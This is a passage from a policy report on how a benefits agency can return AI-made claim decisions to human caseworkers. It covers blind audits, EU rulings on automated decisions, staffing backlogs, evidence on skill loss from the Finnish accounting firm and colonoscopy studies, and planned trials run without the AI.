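The blind comparison is the most direct of the four measures. Caseworkers review 300 of the month's signed claims that they have not seen before, without the AI's answer, its scores and summary, or the signed decision. At 96 minutes per claim, the review takes 480 hours, or three caseworkers for a month, which is 5% of the agency's capacity.

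Suppose the blind decision differs from the AI's answer in 30 of the 300 cases. The checker learns most from what the original signer did in those 30. If the signer sided with the AI in 29, the AI's answer almost always stood where a person working alone would have decided differently. If the signer reached the same result as the blind caseworker in 20, the staff are evidently using their own judgment. In the other 270 cases, the blind caseworker and the AI agreed, so a signer who copied the AI and one who worked the claim out would usually have made the same decision. With a very accurate AI, nearly all the cases are like this, and the checker has to rely on the order of work and the logs.

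Some of the 30 differences will be mistakes by the blind caseworker. A second person can also decide those claims blind, which takes another 48 hours of work. Where both disagree with the AI, the case against the signed decision is much stronger, though two people can still make the same error.

The sample should include enough claims of each type to judge how each is handled. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models an AI system as having correct answers at scattered points and estimating the rest. In this model, the system can be right on one case and wrong on a similar one, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to any particular case. A type that makes up 2% of claims would supply only about six of the 300 in the sample, so the checker should draw extra claims of rare types. The checker should also draw extra refusals, because mistakes there harm claimants most.

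An agency may answer that its AI is so accurate that light review is enough. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for testing this claim. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *n* audited cases are all correct is (1 − *q*) to the power *n*, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*q*. An agency that will accept errors in 1% of claims therefore needs to audit about 300 cases and find no errors before it can say, with 95% confidence, that it meets that standard. If it finds an error, it needs a larger sample. Passing the test would support giving the AI ordinary permission to decide, but it would not mean that the people who signed the existing decisions had made them.

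The blind comparison also assumes that caseworkers can still decide claims well on their own, which may no longer be true if they are out of practice.

### What European courts accept as a human decision

European courts have faced a similar question about credit scores. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what SCHUFA held about her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

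The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. The Court of Justice reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies get round the rule. Under that reading, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it did not make the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

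The GDPR's restriction has an exception for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and an emergency law can provide that authorisation. When the emergency law expires, an agency in the European Union whose staff draw strongly on the AI's answers may be making decisions the GDPR forbids, even if staff sign them, unless another exception applies.

SCHUFA concerned two companies, one scoring and one lending. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, applied the judgment within a single public body. The Austrian employment service, AMS, had built a system called AMAS that estimated each jobseeker's chances of finding work and sorted people into three groups, which affected the help they could get. AMS argued that its advisers made the final decisions. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the court replied that the score could still be decisive, even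 if guidelines and training showed that advisers did not rely on it alone. The judges sent the case back because the lower court had not established which other factors counted, and how much.

On 1 September 2025 the lower court ruled for AMS. The features it accepted as evidence of real human decision, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, were these:

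- an adviser always interviewed the jobseeker before making the assessment;
- advisers could depart from the score, and in some cases had to;
- the system could not overwrite an adviser's correction;
- offices monitored the changes advisers made, so that managers could step in if someone routinely accepted the score.

This list is useful for an agency designing its own process, but the evidence behind it is thin. The reasons PPC Land reports don't include a count of how often advisers departed from the score, and AMS had never begun the compulsory use planned for 2021. The court also gave weight to training, but a 2010 review cited in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* found that training alone does not prevent over-reliance, even among experts. AMS gained little from winning the case because it had already had to delete the data and the project was dead, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS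 on Algorithm* reported.

Courts also disagree about how much a claimant must prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes German regional courts in Bamberg, Bayreuth and Leipzig that readily found the score decisive. The Bayreuth court presumed that it was and left SCHUFA to show otherwise. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich have required specific proof that the score determined the individual decision. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled similarly in June 2026. A lower court had found that a mail-order company's query about a man's credit score could have led to an automatic refusal. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that this possibility was not enough without a concrete decision that the score had decisively shaped.

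A benefits claimant has the advantage of a concrete decision, the refusal letter, but proving what shaped it is difficult. The GDPR lets people ask whether an organisation made an automated decision about them and, if so, for meaningful information about the logic involved. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a February 2025 case in which the EU court interpreted this right, after a woman was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month. A benefits agency can answer such a request properly if it keeps the AI's answer, the caseworker's initial view and the list of documents opened for every claim. If it keeps only signatures, the claimant may be unable to prove that the caseworker relied on the AI, and the agency cannot disprove it.

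### When a quick review is still worth having

Defenders of sign-off can reasonably object that a 24-minute check may catch errors that nobody would otherwise catch. If the AI is wrong on 2% of claims and staff find half of those errors, the check prevents 240 wrong decisions a month, and few claimants would want the agency to stop checking.

Worledge and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that review can be both faster and more accurate. In their study of 66 law students, some used an AI assistant that recommended a finding on each legal requirement and cited the passages behind it. These students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than the others. The gains were largest where the work involved searching long documents. But the students had more time and resources than court staff, and the task consisted of well-defined requirements that a reader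 could check against a highlighted passage. Much of the work on a benefits claim may be similar, but judging whether a claimant's account of a separation is credible is not.

Human review can also make results worse on average. *Man and machine* describes a 2019 experiment in which people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. An agency can test whether review improves its own results by planting errors and counting both the wrong answers staff catch and the right answers they overturn.

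A review can therefore be quick, useful and even a real decision if the caseworker follows the citations and checks them. But it is not reversion if the caseworker could not have found the relevant passage without the AI. An agency that relies on such checks should describe them as review of an AI's work.

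## Staff: whether people can still do the work

An agency can lose the ability to decide cases because it has too few caseworkers or because its caseworkers can no longer decide a case without the AI. Counting staff will reveal a shortage but not a loss of skill. Hiring fixes a shortage, but caseworkers who are out of practice need time on real cases and a colleague who still knows the work well enough to correct them.

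### Counting caseworkers against claims

A checker should count only the people who could decide a claim tomorrow with the system switched off, leaving out vacant posts, trainees, and managers who gave up casework years ago. The agency's monthly capacity without the AI is that number multiplied by the claims each person decided in a month before the agency began using it. The benefits agency has 60 people who can do this and needs 240 to keep up with its 24,000 claims a month.

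The time the agency takes to close that gap matters as much as the gap's size. Suppose the agency switches the AI off on the day the permission expires, with no claims waiting, and hires 30 people at the start of each of the next six months. Each new hire trains for six months and then decides claims at the full pace.

| Month after expiry | Caseworkers deciding | Trainees | Claims decided | Backlog at month's end |
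|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 6,000 | 36,000 |
| 3 | 60 | 90 | 6,000 | 54,000 |
| 4 | 60 | 120 | 6,000 | 72,000 |
| 5 | 60 | 150 | 6,000 | 90,000 |
| 6 | 60 | 180 | 6,000 | 108,000 |
| 7 | 90 | 150 | 9,000 | 123,000 |
| 8 | 120 | 120 | 12,000 | 135,000 |
| 9 | 150 | 90 | 15,000 | 144,000 |
| 10 | 180 | 60 | 18,000 | 150,000 |
| 11 | 210 | 30 | 21,000 | 153,000 |
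| 12 | 240 | 0 | 24,000 | 153,000 |

The backlog reaches 153,000 claims, more than six months' worth of intake, before capacity matches demand in month 12. By month 6 the agency has recruited everyone it needs and has 240 people on the payroll, but it is deciding no more claims than on the day after expiry. A checker who looked only at headcount that month would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

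By month 12 the agency can keep up with new claims but has nobody to spare for the old ones, so the backlog stays at 153,000. If caseworkers take claims in order, someone who applies that month waits more than six months for a decision. Clearing the backlog within a year would take another 12,750 decisions a month, or about 128 more caseworkers, who would also need training.

### Which assumptions drive the backlog

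All these figures are invented. To show which ones matter, each row below changes one thing and keeps the rest of the plan the same.

| Change to the plan | Backlog at its peak |
|---|---|
| None | 153,000 |
| Training takes 3 months | 99,000 |
| Training takes 12 months | 261,000 |
| The agency hires all 180 people in month 1 | 108,000 |
| It hires 15 a month for a year | 207,000 |
| Claims fall back to 20,000 a month | 110,000 |
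| New caseworkers work at half pace for their first two months | 171,000 |
| Each trainee takes up a quarter of a working caseworker's time | 180,000 |
| One trainee in five leaves during training | No peak: it goes on growing by 3,600 a month |
| 80 former caseworkers return in month 2, and the agency hires 100 new people | 80,000 |
| Hiring starts six months before expiry | 45,000 |
| Hiring starts 11 months before expiry | None |

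Training time has the largest effect on the backlog. Each extra month of training adds 18,000 claims, because only the original 60 caseworkers are deciding them that month. Hiring faster has less effect, since even hiring 180 recruits on the first day would leave a backlog of 108,000.

The plan also has no margin. If one trainee in five leaves, the agency ends up with 204 caseworkers and never catches up. Training takes up caseworkers' time too. In month 6 there are 180 trainees and 60 working caseworkers, so if each trainee needs a quarter of a caseworker's time, training would occupy 45 of the 60.

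Bringing back people who used to do the job is the cheapest remedy. The agency moved some of its original 200 caseworkers to other work, and if 80 of them could return after a month's refresher training, the backlog would be about half as large. But other parts of the agency would lose them, and some of the caseworkers may not want to come back.

The agency could have avoided the backlog entirely by recruiting early. But the emergency law lasted only 12 months, so the agency would have had to start recruiting in the second month to be ready when the law expired. Few managers would ask for 180 new staff just as a new system was taking over the work, so a legislature that wants people to make the decisions again may need to fund recruitment in the emergency law itself.

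A checker can replace the invented assumptions with the agency's own records, which should show how long the last group of recruits took to reach full pace, how many left in their first year, and how many former caseworkers still work somewhere in the organisation.

### Employers who took people back

Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that an organisation can cut staffing too far without noticing. Managers see plausible AI output and infer that AI has replaced the human skill behind such work. They stop hiring, and the harm appears later, when experienced people leave and there are no juniors to replace them. The argument is conceptual, with no new data, and its examples are of companies cutting staff or hiring less, not of companies regretting it.

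Some companies have publicly reversed course on replacing customer service staff with AI. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company's focus on cutting costs had reduced quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. The AI continued to handle most enquiries. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because of a new AI voice system. The staff's union challenged the cuts, saying calls were increasing, and in August the bank withdrew them and admitted it had misjudged the need for the jobs.

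We can't tell from two cases how often this happens, since companies that cut staff and struggle quietly don't make the news. The Australian bank could reverse its decision within weeks because it still employed the people, while Klarna had to recruit. Both were filling customer service jobs, which people can usually learn much faster than benefits law.

### A Finnish accounting firm, 2008 to 2017

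A Finnish accounting firm that switched off a specialised program in 2015 still had accountants, but they could no longer do the task it had automated. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first reported the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) returned to it with more interviews. The researchers had gone to the firm, which has nearly 1,000 employees and whose name they disguise, to study automation in general, but changed their subject when experienced accountants said they were struggling.

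The task was accounting for fixed assets such as buildings, machinery and vehicles. A company spreads the cost of these over several years, but Finnish accounting and tax rules can produce different amounts for the same year. An accountant has to track the difference, because if nobody adjusts for it, it accumulates and becomes very hard to trace. From 2008 the program did all of this. Staff entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures and filled in a report identical to the tax office's own form. The tax office had routinely sent queries, but these almost stopped.

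In 2015 managers replaced the fixed-asset program with a general accounting system so that everyone would use the same platform. The new system had no function for fixed assets, and the accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been allocating the depreciation differences, which the old program had done automatically. Some of the accountants hadn't known the step existed, so they had been unable to tell managers what the new system would need. The firm had to pay the old program's supplier to trace the errors and produce correct reports.

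Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with a causal loop. People can lighten a burdensome task by doing it attentively, which builds skill until the work becomes easier, or by handing it to software, which brings relief at once. An organisation can do both, but software that hardly ever fails makes people complacent. They pay less attention to the steps, stop keeping up with the rules and stop checking the results. As their skill declines, the task becomes harder to do by hand, and they rely on the software more. In a parallel loop, the software improves the firm's results, so managers see no reason to insist on training, and staff practise even less.

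The firm had taken precautions that regulators often recommend. One accountant attended outside training and told the others about changes in the law. The program could also explain its calculations. But the others paid little attention in the internal sessions, because they knew the supplier would update the program anyway, and they rarely opened the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that the explanations may even have encouraged reliance, since staff knew they could look things up if needed. The accountant who had kept up with the rules disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon after, taking most of the remaining expertise.

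The accountants recovered their skills slowly, mostly by improvising. They looked up old client records that the discontinued program could still display, and used its spreadsheet forms to work out how it had calculated its figures. They read the law and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments and solved example cases together. The firm made outside training compulsory and had staff write down the procedures as they relearned them. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, skills were clearly improving. The firm then added some automation to the new system, and this time tried to keep the knowledge within the team.

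The evidence comes from interviews after the event with only four affected people at one firm, and nobody tested their skills before or after. The firm had used the program for over a decade according to the first report, but for seven years according to the second. The specific failures are more convincing than any general rate of decline, because the tax office and the clients noticed them independently.

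The 2018 report also shows that "loss" covers two conditions. One accountant had done the work by hand before the program arrived and had forgotten much of it, while another had never done it by hand. An agency should therefore list which staff decided cases before the emergency and which joined later. A refresher may be enough for people who once knew the work, but the others need the full training, and the backlog calculation should count them as trainees. Most staff will probably be in the first group after a 12-month emergency, but they may not be after several renewals.

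### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most cited measurement of skill after AI use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

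The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

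The study was observational, and critics have offered several other explanations for the drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a substantial effect, but in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks some confounding probably remains. Zhou also points out that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

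Workload is another possible explanation, since tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

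If Osmani is right about habits, the skill should return once the AI is gone. A Norwegian trial tested something close to that. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three successive periods, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

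| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Individually, six of the 13 did worse, five did better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish result to timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian design is closer to an agency whose permission has expired, while the Polish one is closer to an agency that returns only some decisions to people.

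The trial is reassuring but doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Caseworkers whose AI reads the file and drafts the decision could lose more skill.

Other research on colonoscopy is consistent with the Norwegian trial. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline and the best doctors kept improving, though over three years ordinary experience could hide some loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it a reassuring signal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a search that found only one study, the Polish one, with direct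 evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

People the agency recruited during the emergency may have learned the job with AI, and studies of training with AI have had mixed results. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI and doctors who had trained without it. Those who had trained with it scored better on quality measures in their later examinations, but the study included only six doctors. School students who practised with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had never had it, while a version that gave hints and withheld the answers did not cause this harm. If the agency's AI drafted whole decisions, it resembled the unrestricted version.

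### A mathematical model of skill and delegation

The student results come from a study cited in *The enrichment paradox*, in which Park, Kim and Han (2026) try to turn findings like these into a general law. Their model tracks people's ability to do a task (*H*) and the share of the task they delegate to AI (*D*), each on a scale from 0 to 1.

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

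The first equation describes how people's ability changes as they learn and forget. They learn at speed α, but only on the share of work they still do themselves, 1 − *D*. They learn slowly when they know very little, and again when they approach mastery. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no ability start learning. People forget at speed β, in proportion to how much they know and how much they delegate.

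The second equation describes how delegation spreads. People delegate more when the AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own, and γ measures how strongly they respond to the gap. The last term adds social pressure, which grows as others delegate, and δ sets its strength. The two equations reinforce each other because people forget as they delegate, which widens the gap between them and the AI and leads them to delegate more.

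When *K* is below 1, people end up either keeping their full ability and delegating nothing, or delegating everything and losing all ability, depending on where the system starts. Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people with some randomness. Average ability stayed above 0.80 as long as *K* was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. They conclude that a small improvement in AI when *K* is near 0.85 can cause human ability to collapse.

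The evidence for this is much weaker than the equations suggest. The paper estimates the forgetting speed β for four fields, using one observation for each and the formula β = −ln(1 − decline)/*t*. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the detection rate fell by 21% of its original value, and the paper takes the exposure to be 12 weeks, so β is about 0.02 a week. Any other decline would also have fitted perfectly, with a different β. The paper acknowledges that such estimates have zero degrees of freedom. The formula also omits the learning term, so these four fits cannot test the part of the model that produces the collapse.

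Some of the inputs are rough too. For aviation, Park and colleagues cite a study in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, and treat that as a 38% loss of ability in the average pilot. For navigation, they derive a 30% decline over three years from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory.

Their largest test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The three-parameter model accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores. It also does better than two simpler curves, which needed 16 and 30 parameters, on a standard comparison that penalises extra parameters. But the researchers measured delegation by the spread of internet access, and much else changed in schools over those two decades. They accept that the data cannot establish a cause. They also describe the threshold as a hypothesis, saying that current evidence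 supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold.

The most alarming claim is that lost ability is practically gone for good, and it doesn't follow from their own numbers. In a supplement they state that people starting from zero, with the AI removed, would need about 2,000 units of time to recover half their ability. Solving the first equation with the values they give there (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01, *D* = 0) yields:

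*t* = ln(0.51 / (0.5 × 0.01)) / (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92

The main text gives a similar figure of about 78. At the standard forgetting speed of 0.03, complete delegation halves a full ability in about 23 units. Relearning from nothing is therefore about four times slower, which is a serious setback but far from permanent. The Finnish accountants didn't start from nothing, and they were recovering within two years.

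The model is more useful as a reason to have people keep doing some work without AI from the start. In the simulation with *K* at 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised average ability from 0.16 to 0.31. This is a reported gain of 92%, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full ability. Requiring two fifths raised it to 0.53. The exact numbers deserve little trust, but the direction agrees with the Finnish case, where the accountants lost skill in work they had stopped doing.

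### Testing the caseworkers

Caseworkers' skill is tested on old claims with known answers. Two experienced people, working separately and without the AI, first settle the right decision on each claim. The claims should include types that the AI has been deciding almost alone. Each of the 60 caseworkers then decides 20 claims with the AI switched off. At 96 minutes a claim, the test takes each caseworker 32 hours, which is a fifth of the whole agency's capacity for a month. Testing a smaller sample of caseworkers would take less time.

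The results are much more reliable for the group than for any one person. A caseworker who gets 90% of claims right will score 16 or lower out of 20 about 13% of the time, so a single poor score is weak evidence about that person. An average across 1,200 decisions is reliable to within about two percentage points and can show which types of claim people can no longer handle.

The test should record time as well as accuracy, since people who are out of practice may reach the right answer slowly. If each caseworker can now complete only 75 claims a month, the agency needs 320 caseworkers instead of 240 and has to redo its backlog calculation.

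The agency should repeat the test after six weeks of work without the AI. If the Norwegian doctors are a guide, some of the early errors will disappear on their own, and the agency won't need to send everyone on a course. If the scores don't improve, the caseworkers will need retraining, written procedures and practice in using them.

A test on individual claims can still miss what went wrong in Finland, where people didn't know that a step existed. Caseworkers should write down every step in deciding a claim before they see any list. The checker should then compare their answers with what the AI system does, because any step that nobody names will stop happening when the AI is switched off.

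The checker should also ask whom caseworkers turn to with a hard claim. If they all name the same person, the agency's skill depends on that person. The Finnish firm depended on one person in this way, and lost them soon after it decided to drop the program.

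## Manual procedures: whether the old way of working still exists

Caseworkers who can still judge a claim also need forms to record it on, current rules to apply and the authority to sign. An agency can lose all of these through disuse while an AI decides its claims. Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that the ability to refuse a system is of little use unless people can do something else instead. For the benefits agency, the alternative is a manual procedure that staff can use on the day the AI is switched off.

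### What a manual procedure contains

The procedure has at least five parts, and each can go out of date separately.

| Part | What should exist | How to check that it is current |
|---|---|---|
| Forms | Application forms, decision forms and letters that staff can complete without the AI | Fill in a full set for one claim |
| Decision rules | Guidance that leads a caseworker from the evidence to a decision | Look in it for every change in the law since the AI took over |
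| Powers to sign | A list of who may approve, refuse and pay | Compare the list with the permissions in the case system |
| Appeal routes | People who may change a decision and can reach their own view of it | Follow one recent appeal from start to finish |
| Access to records | Accounts and screens that let a caseworker read the whole file | Ask a caseworker to find five documents with the AI off |

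The quickest way to check all five is to ask a caseworker to take a claim that arrived last week from application to decision letter using only the manual. Each time the caseworker has to guess, ask a colleague or open the AI system, the checker has found a gap.

Guidance that looks complete can still be wrong. If the legislature changed the income limit during the emergency, the supplier will have updated the AI, but nobody had much reason to update the manual while it was out of use.

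Staff may also be following rules that nobody wrote down. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what withdrawn AI systems leave behind, argues that organisations can keep a system's categories and thresholds as informal "best practices". If the AI sent everyone with irregular earnings for a fraud check, caseworkers may keep doing so out of habit. The checker can find such habits by asking caseworkers to name the rule behind each step.

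Authority to sign decisions is usually set in both a legal document and the case system's settings. A caseworker with full legal authority still can't refuse a claim if an administrator removed that option from the system during the emergency. Appeals also need checking, because a claimant who objects to a caseworker's decision may in effect get the AI's decision if the appeals team still relies on the AI's summary.

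Some work has no manual version to return to. The French railway SNCF, for example, has far too few people to watch all its cameras, so most of the images go unwatched without software. An organisation in that position can return the work to people only by doing less of it, and it should say so openly.

### Hospitals that lost their computers

Some of the best records of major outages come from hospitals, where the outages served as unplanned tests of manual procedures. The hospitals lost access to their IT systems in general, including patient records, laboratory links and email, rather than to AI specifically. An agency whose AI permission expires keeps its email and most of its other systems, so it should find the change easier.

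On 14 May 2021, criminals used ransomware to encrypt files on the network of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) so that they could demand payment. The HSE, which runs the country's public health services from about 4,000 sites, shut down its whole network to contain the damage. Many clinicians went back to pen and paper at once, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE. Getting off paper took far longer, as only about half of the HSE's applications were working after a month and restoring 99% of them took 130 days. Recovery would probably have been considerably slower if the attackers had not released a decryption key within a week.

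*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reports that radiotherapy stopped at five centres and that the HSE arranged for private hospitals to treat urgent patients. Staff could still take X-rays but could not look up old ones or share new ones across the network. Updating records on paper was slower, and hand-overs between staff became harder. Without the software's prompts for missing information, staff may have left some of it out. When the systems came back, staff had to enter the paper notes, and the HSE reported that some data could not be recovered.

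PwC judged that the services best equipped for a long outage were arguably those that still relied on paper records. By contrast, *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* explains that radiotherapy departments have commonly gone paperless, which makes them particularly vulnerable.

Poor planning caused much of what went wrong. Some hospitals could not open their continuity plans because they had no printed copies. Nobody had settled in advance which decisions belonged to the HSE and which to the hospitals, and some hospitals and community services went against HSE guidance when they thought it best. Some patients were told to come in unless they heard otherwise, while others were told not to come in unless they heard otherwise. The HSE took a week to give doctors, nurses and midwives clinical indemnity, which protects them if a patient sues. Staff had designed many of their workarounds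 for a brief failure of a single system, and these could not be sustained for months.

Nobody measured the harm to patients. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. But hospitals were also cancelling appointments because of Covid-19, and the auditor found it difficult to separate the two effects. The HSE spent about €51 million on the attack in 2021. That figure excludes the independently run public hospitals and the staff time spent on paper records. *A resilient workforce*, a study of Irish health staff, concludes that their efforts made up for weak systems, but may have done lasting harm to their wellbeing.

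Two attacks in 2024 produced clearer signs of harm. Ascension, which ran about 140 hospitals in the United States, lost access to its electronic patient records on 8 May and restored it by 14 June. Clinicians told KFF Health News about medication errors and delayed or lost test results while working on paper. On 3 June, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for hospitals in south-east London. Staff could not match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so they used more type O, which is safe for most people, and the blood service had to appeal for donors. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

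A missing record can stop work that people are able to do. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, describes a cyberattack on a hospital in Dax, France. The hospital could no longer trace which instruments its staff had sterilised, so it cancelled operations.

Harm may also spread to other organisations. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* links one attack to disruption at neighbouring hospitals that had not been attacked. If a benefits agency slows down, the first signs may appear at food banks and council offices, so a checker should ask them as well.

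### Setting up a trial without the AI

In a planned trial, staff handle claims with the AI switched off for a fixed period. The trial should ideally take place several months before the permission expires, which leaves time to fix any problems. PwC recommended that the HSE rehearse every year for the loss of critical systems and make the exercises more complex over time.

The benefits agency could assign 12 of its 60 caseworkers for four weeks to handle 1,200 claims without the AI, as many as 12 people used to decide in a month. It should draw these claims at random from new ones, before the AI has processed them. The team should first spend a week working on copies of old claims, which will expose missing forms and locked accounts without delaying anyone's money. The trial also needs real claims, because staff can't use copies to test whether they can get a missing payslip from an employer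 or send a payment.

The team must work without anything the AI produces, including pre-filled boxes and sorted documents, and managers should check the system's logs to confirm this. Managers should also check whether staff are using other tools in its place. HSE staff used WhatsApp and personal email during the attack, and a caseworker under pressure might paste a claim into a public chatbot.

Managers should write down the pass marks before the first day, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. For the invented agency they might be:

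| Measure | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An average of at least 90 claims per caseworker | Allows for some loss from the old pace of 100 |
| Accuracy | No more than 8 errors in 300 claims that other staff decide again | Gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 5% |
| Backlog | No claim waits more than 15 working days | Stops staff from meeting the speed target by leaving hard claims until last |

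A team can pass a trial of the manual procedure even if the agency has far too few staff to handle its full workload that way, so the agency should recalculate its staffing needs using the speed measured in the trial.

The trial would also occupy three more caseworkers for the month, because the 300 claims must be decided again blind. The remaining 45 would have to sign the other 22,800 claims, with about 19 minutes for each instead of 24. Unless the agency pays for overtime or borrows staff, it will check the AI's other decisions less carefully that month.

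One named manager should be able to stop the trial under conditions the agency sets in advance. The manager might stop it if an urgent claim waits more than three days, or if the first 100 rechecked claims contain more than ten errors. Staff then mark every open claim as decided, partly decided or untouched, so that nobody loses a claim or pays it twice, and copy any paper notes into the main record. The HSE's experience suggests allowing plenty of time for this. PwC advised walking through the return to normal working beforehand to find gaps.

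While the permission lasts, the agency can send open claims back to the AI. After expiry that may be unlawful, so the agency will need a different fallback, such as provisional payments that it corrects later.

### How a trial can mislead

Managers who want a trial to succeed will be tempted to choose their best people and simple claims, which can greatly change the result. Suppose a simple claim takes one hour by hand and a difficult one takes three. If three claims in ten are difficult, the agency's average is 96 minutes. If only one in ten of the trial claims is difficult, the average falls to 72 minutes, and the agency would conclude that it needs 180 caseworkers when it needs 240. Choosing both the staff and the claims at random prevents this.

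An agency that would rather keep the AI may be tempted to run the manual trial with poor forms and no preparation, then present the failure as proof that people can't cope without it. An outside body, such as an auditor, should therefore approve the pass marks and the choice of cases.

Four weeks may also be too short to show whether people can keep up the pace. PwC described Irish health staff going "above and beyond" after the attack. Caseworkers who know managers are watching may likewise work through their lunch breaks for a month, but not for a year. They may also get help from colleagues outside the trial who still have the AI. But people who are out of practice will be slow at first, so a procedure that would have worked well by the fourth week could fail a one-week trial. Comparing the first two weeks with the last two will show whether the team is speeding up or tiring.

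A trial that finds faults is useful only if someone then fixes them. HSE sites had recorded lessons from earlier incidents, but PwC found little evidence that anyone was responsible for acting on them.

### Two permissions that ended in a real stop

In Australia and the United States, two pandemic arrangements stopped in practice when their legal basis ended. Neither had involved handing decisions to an AI. In both cases, the older way of working was still running when the new one stopped.

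Australia launched COVIDSafe in April 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, so that health officials could trace the contacts of people with Covid-19. Human contact tracers carried on throughout and barely needed the app. About 7.9 million people registered, but only 792 uploaded data after testing positive. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Failed COVIDSafe app deleted* reports that the app found only two cases and 17 close contacts that tracers had not already found. This is a press release from a new government criticising its predecessor, but the department's formal report also describes the app as having fallen out of use.

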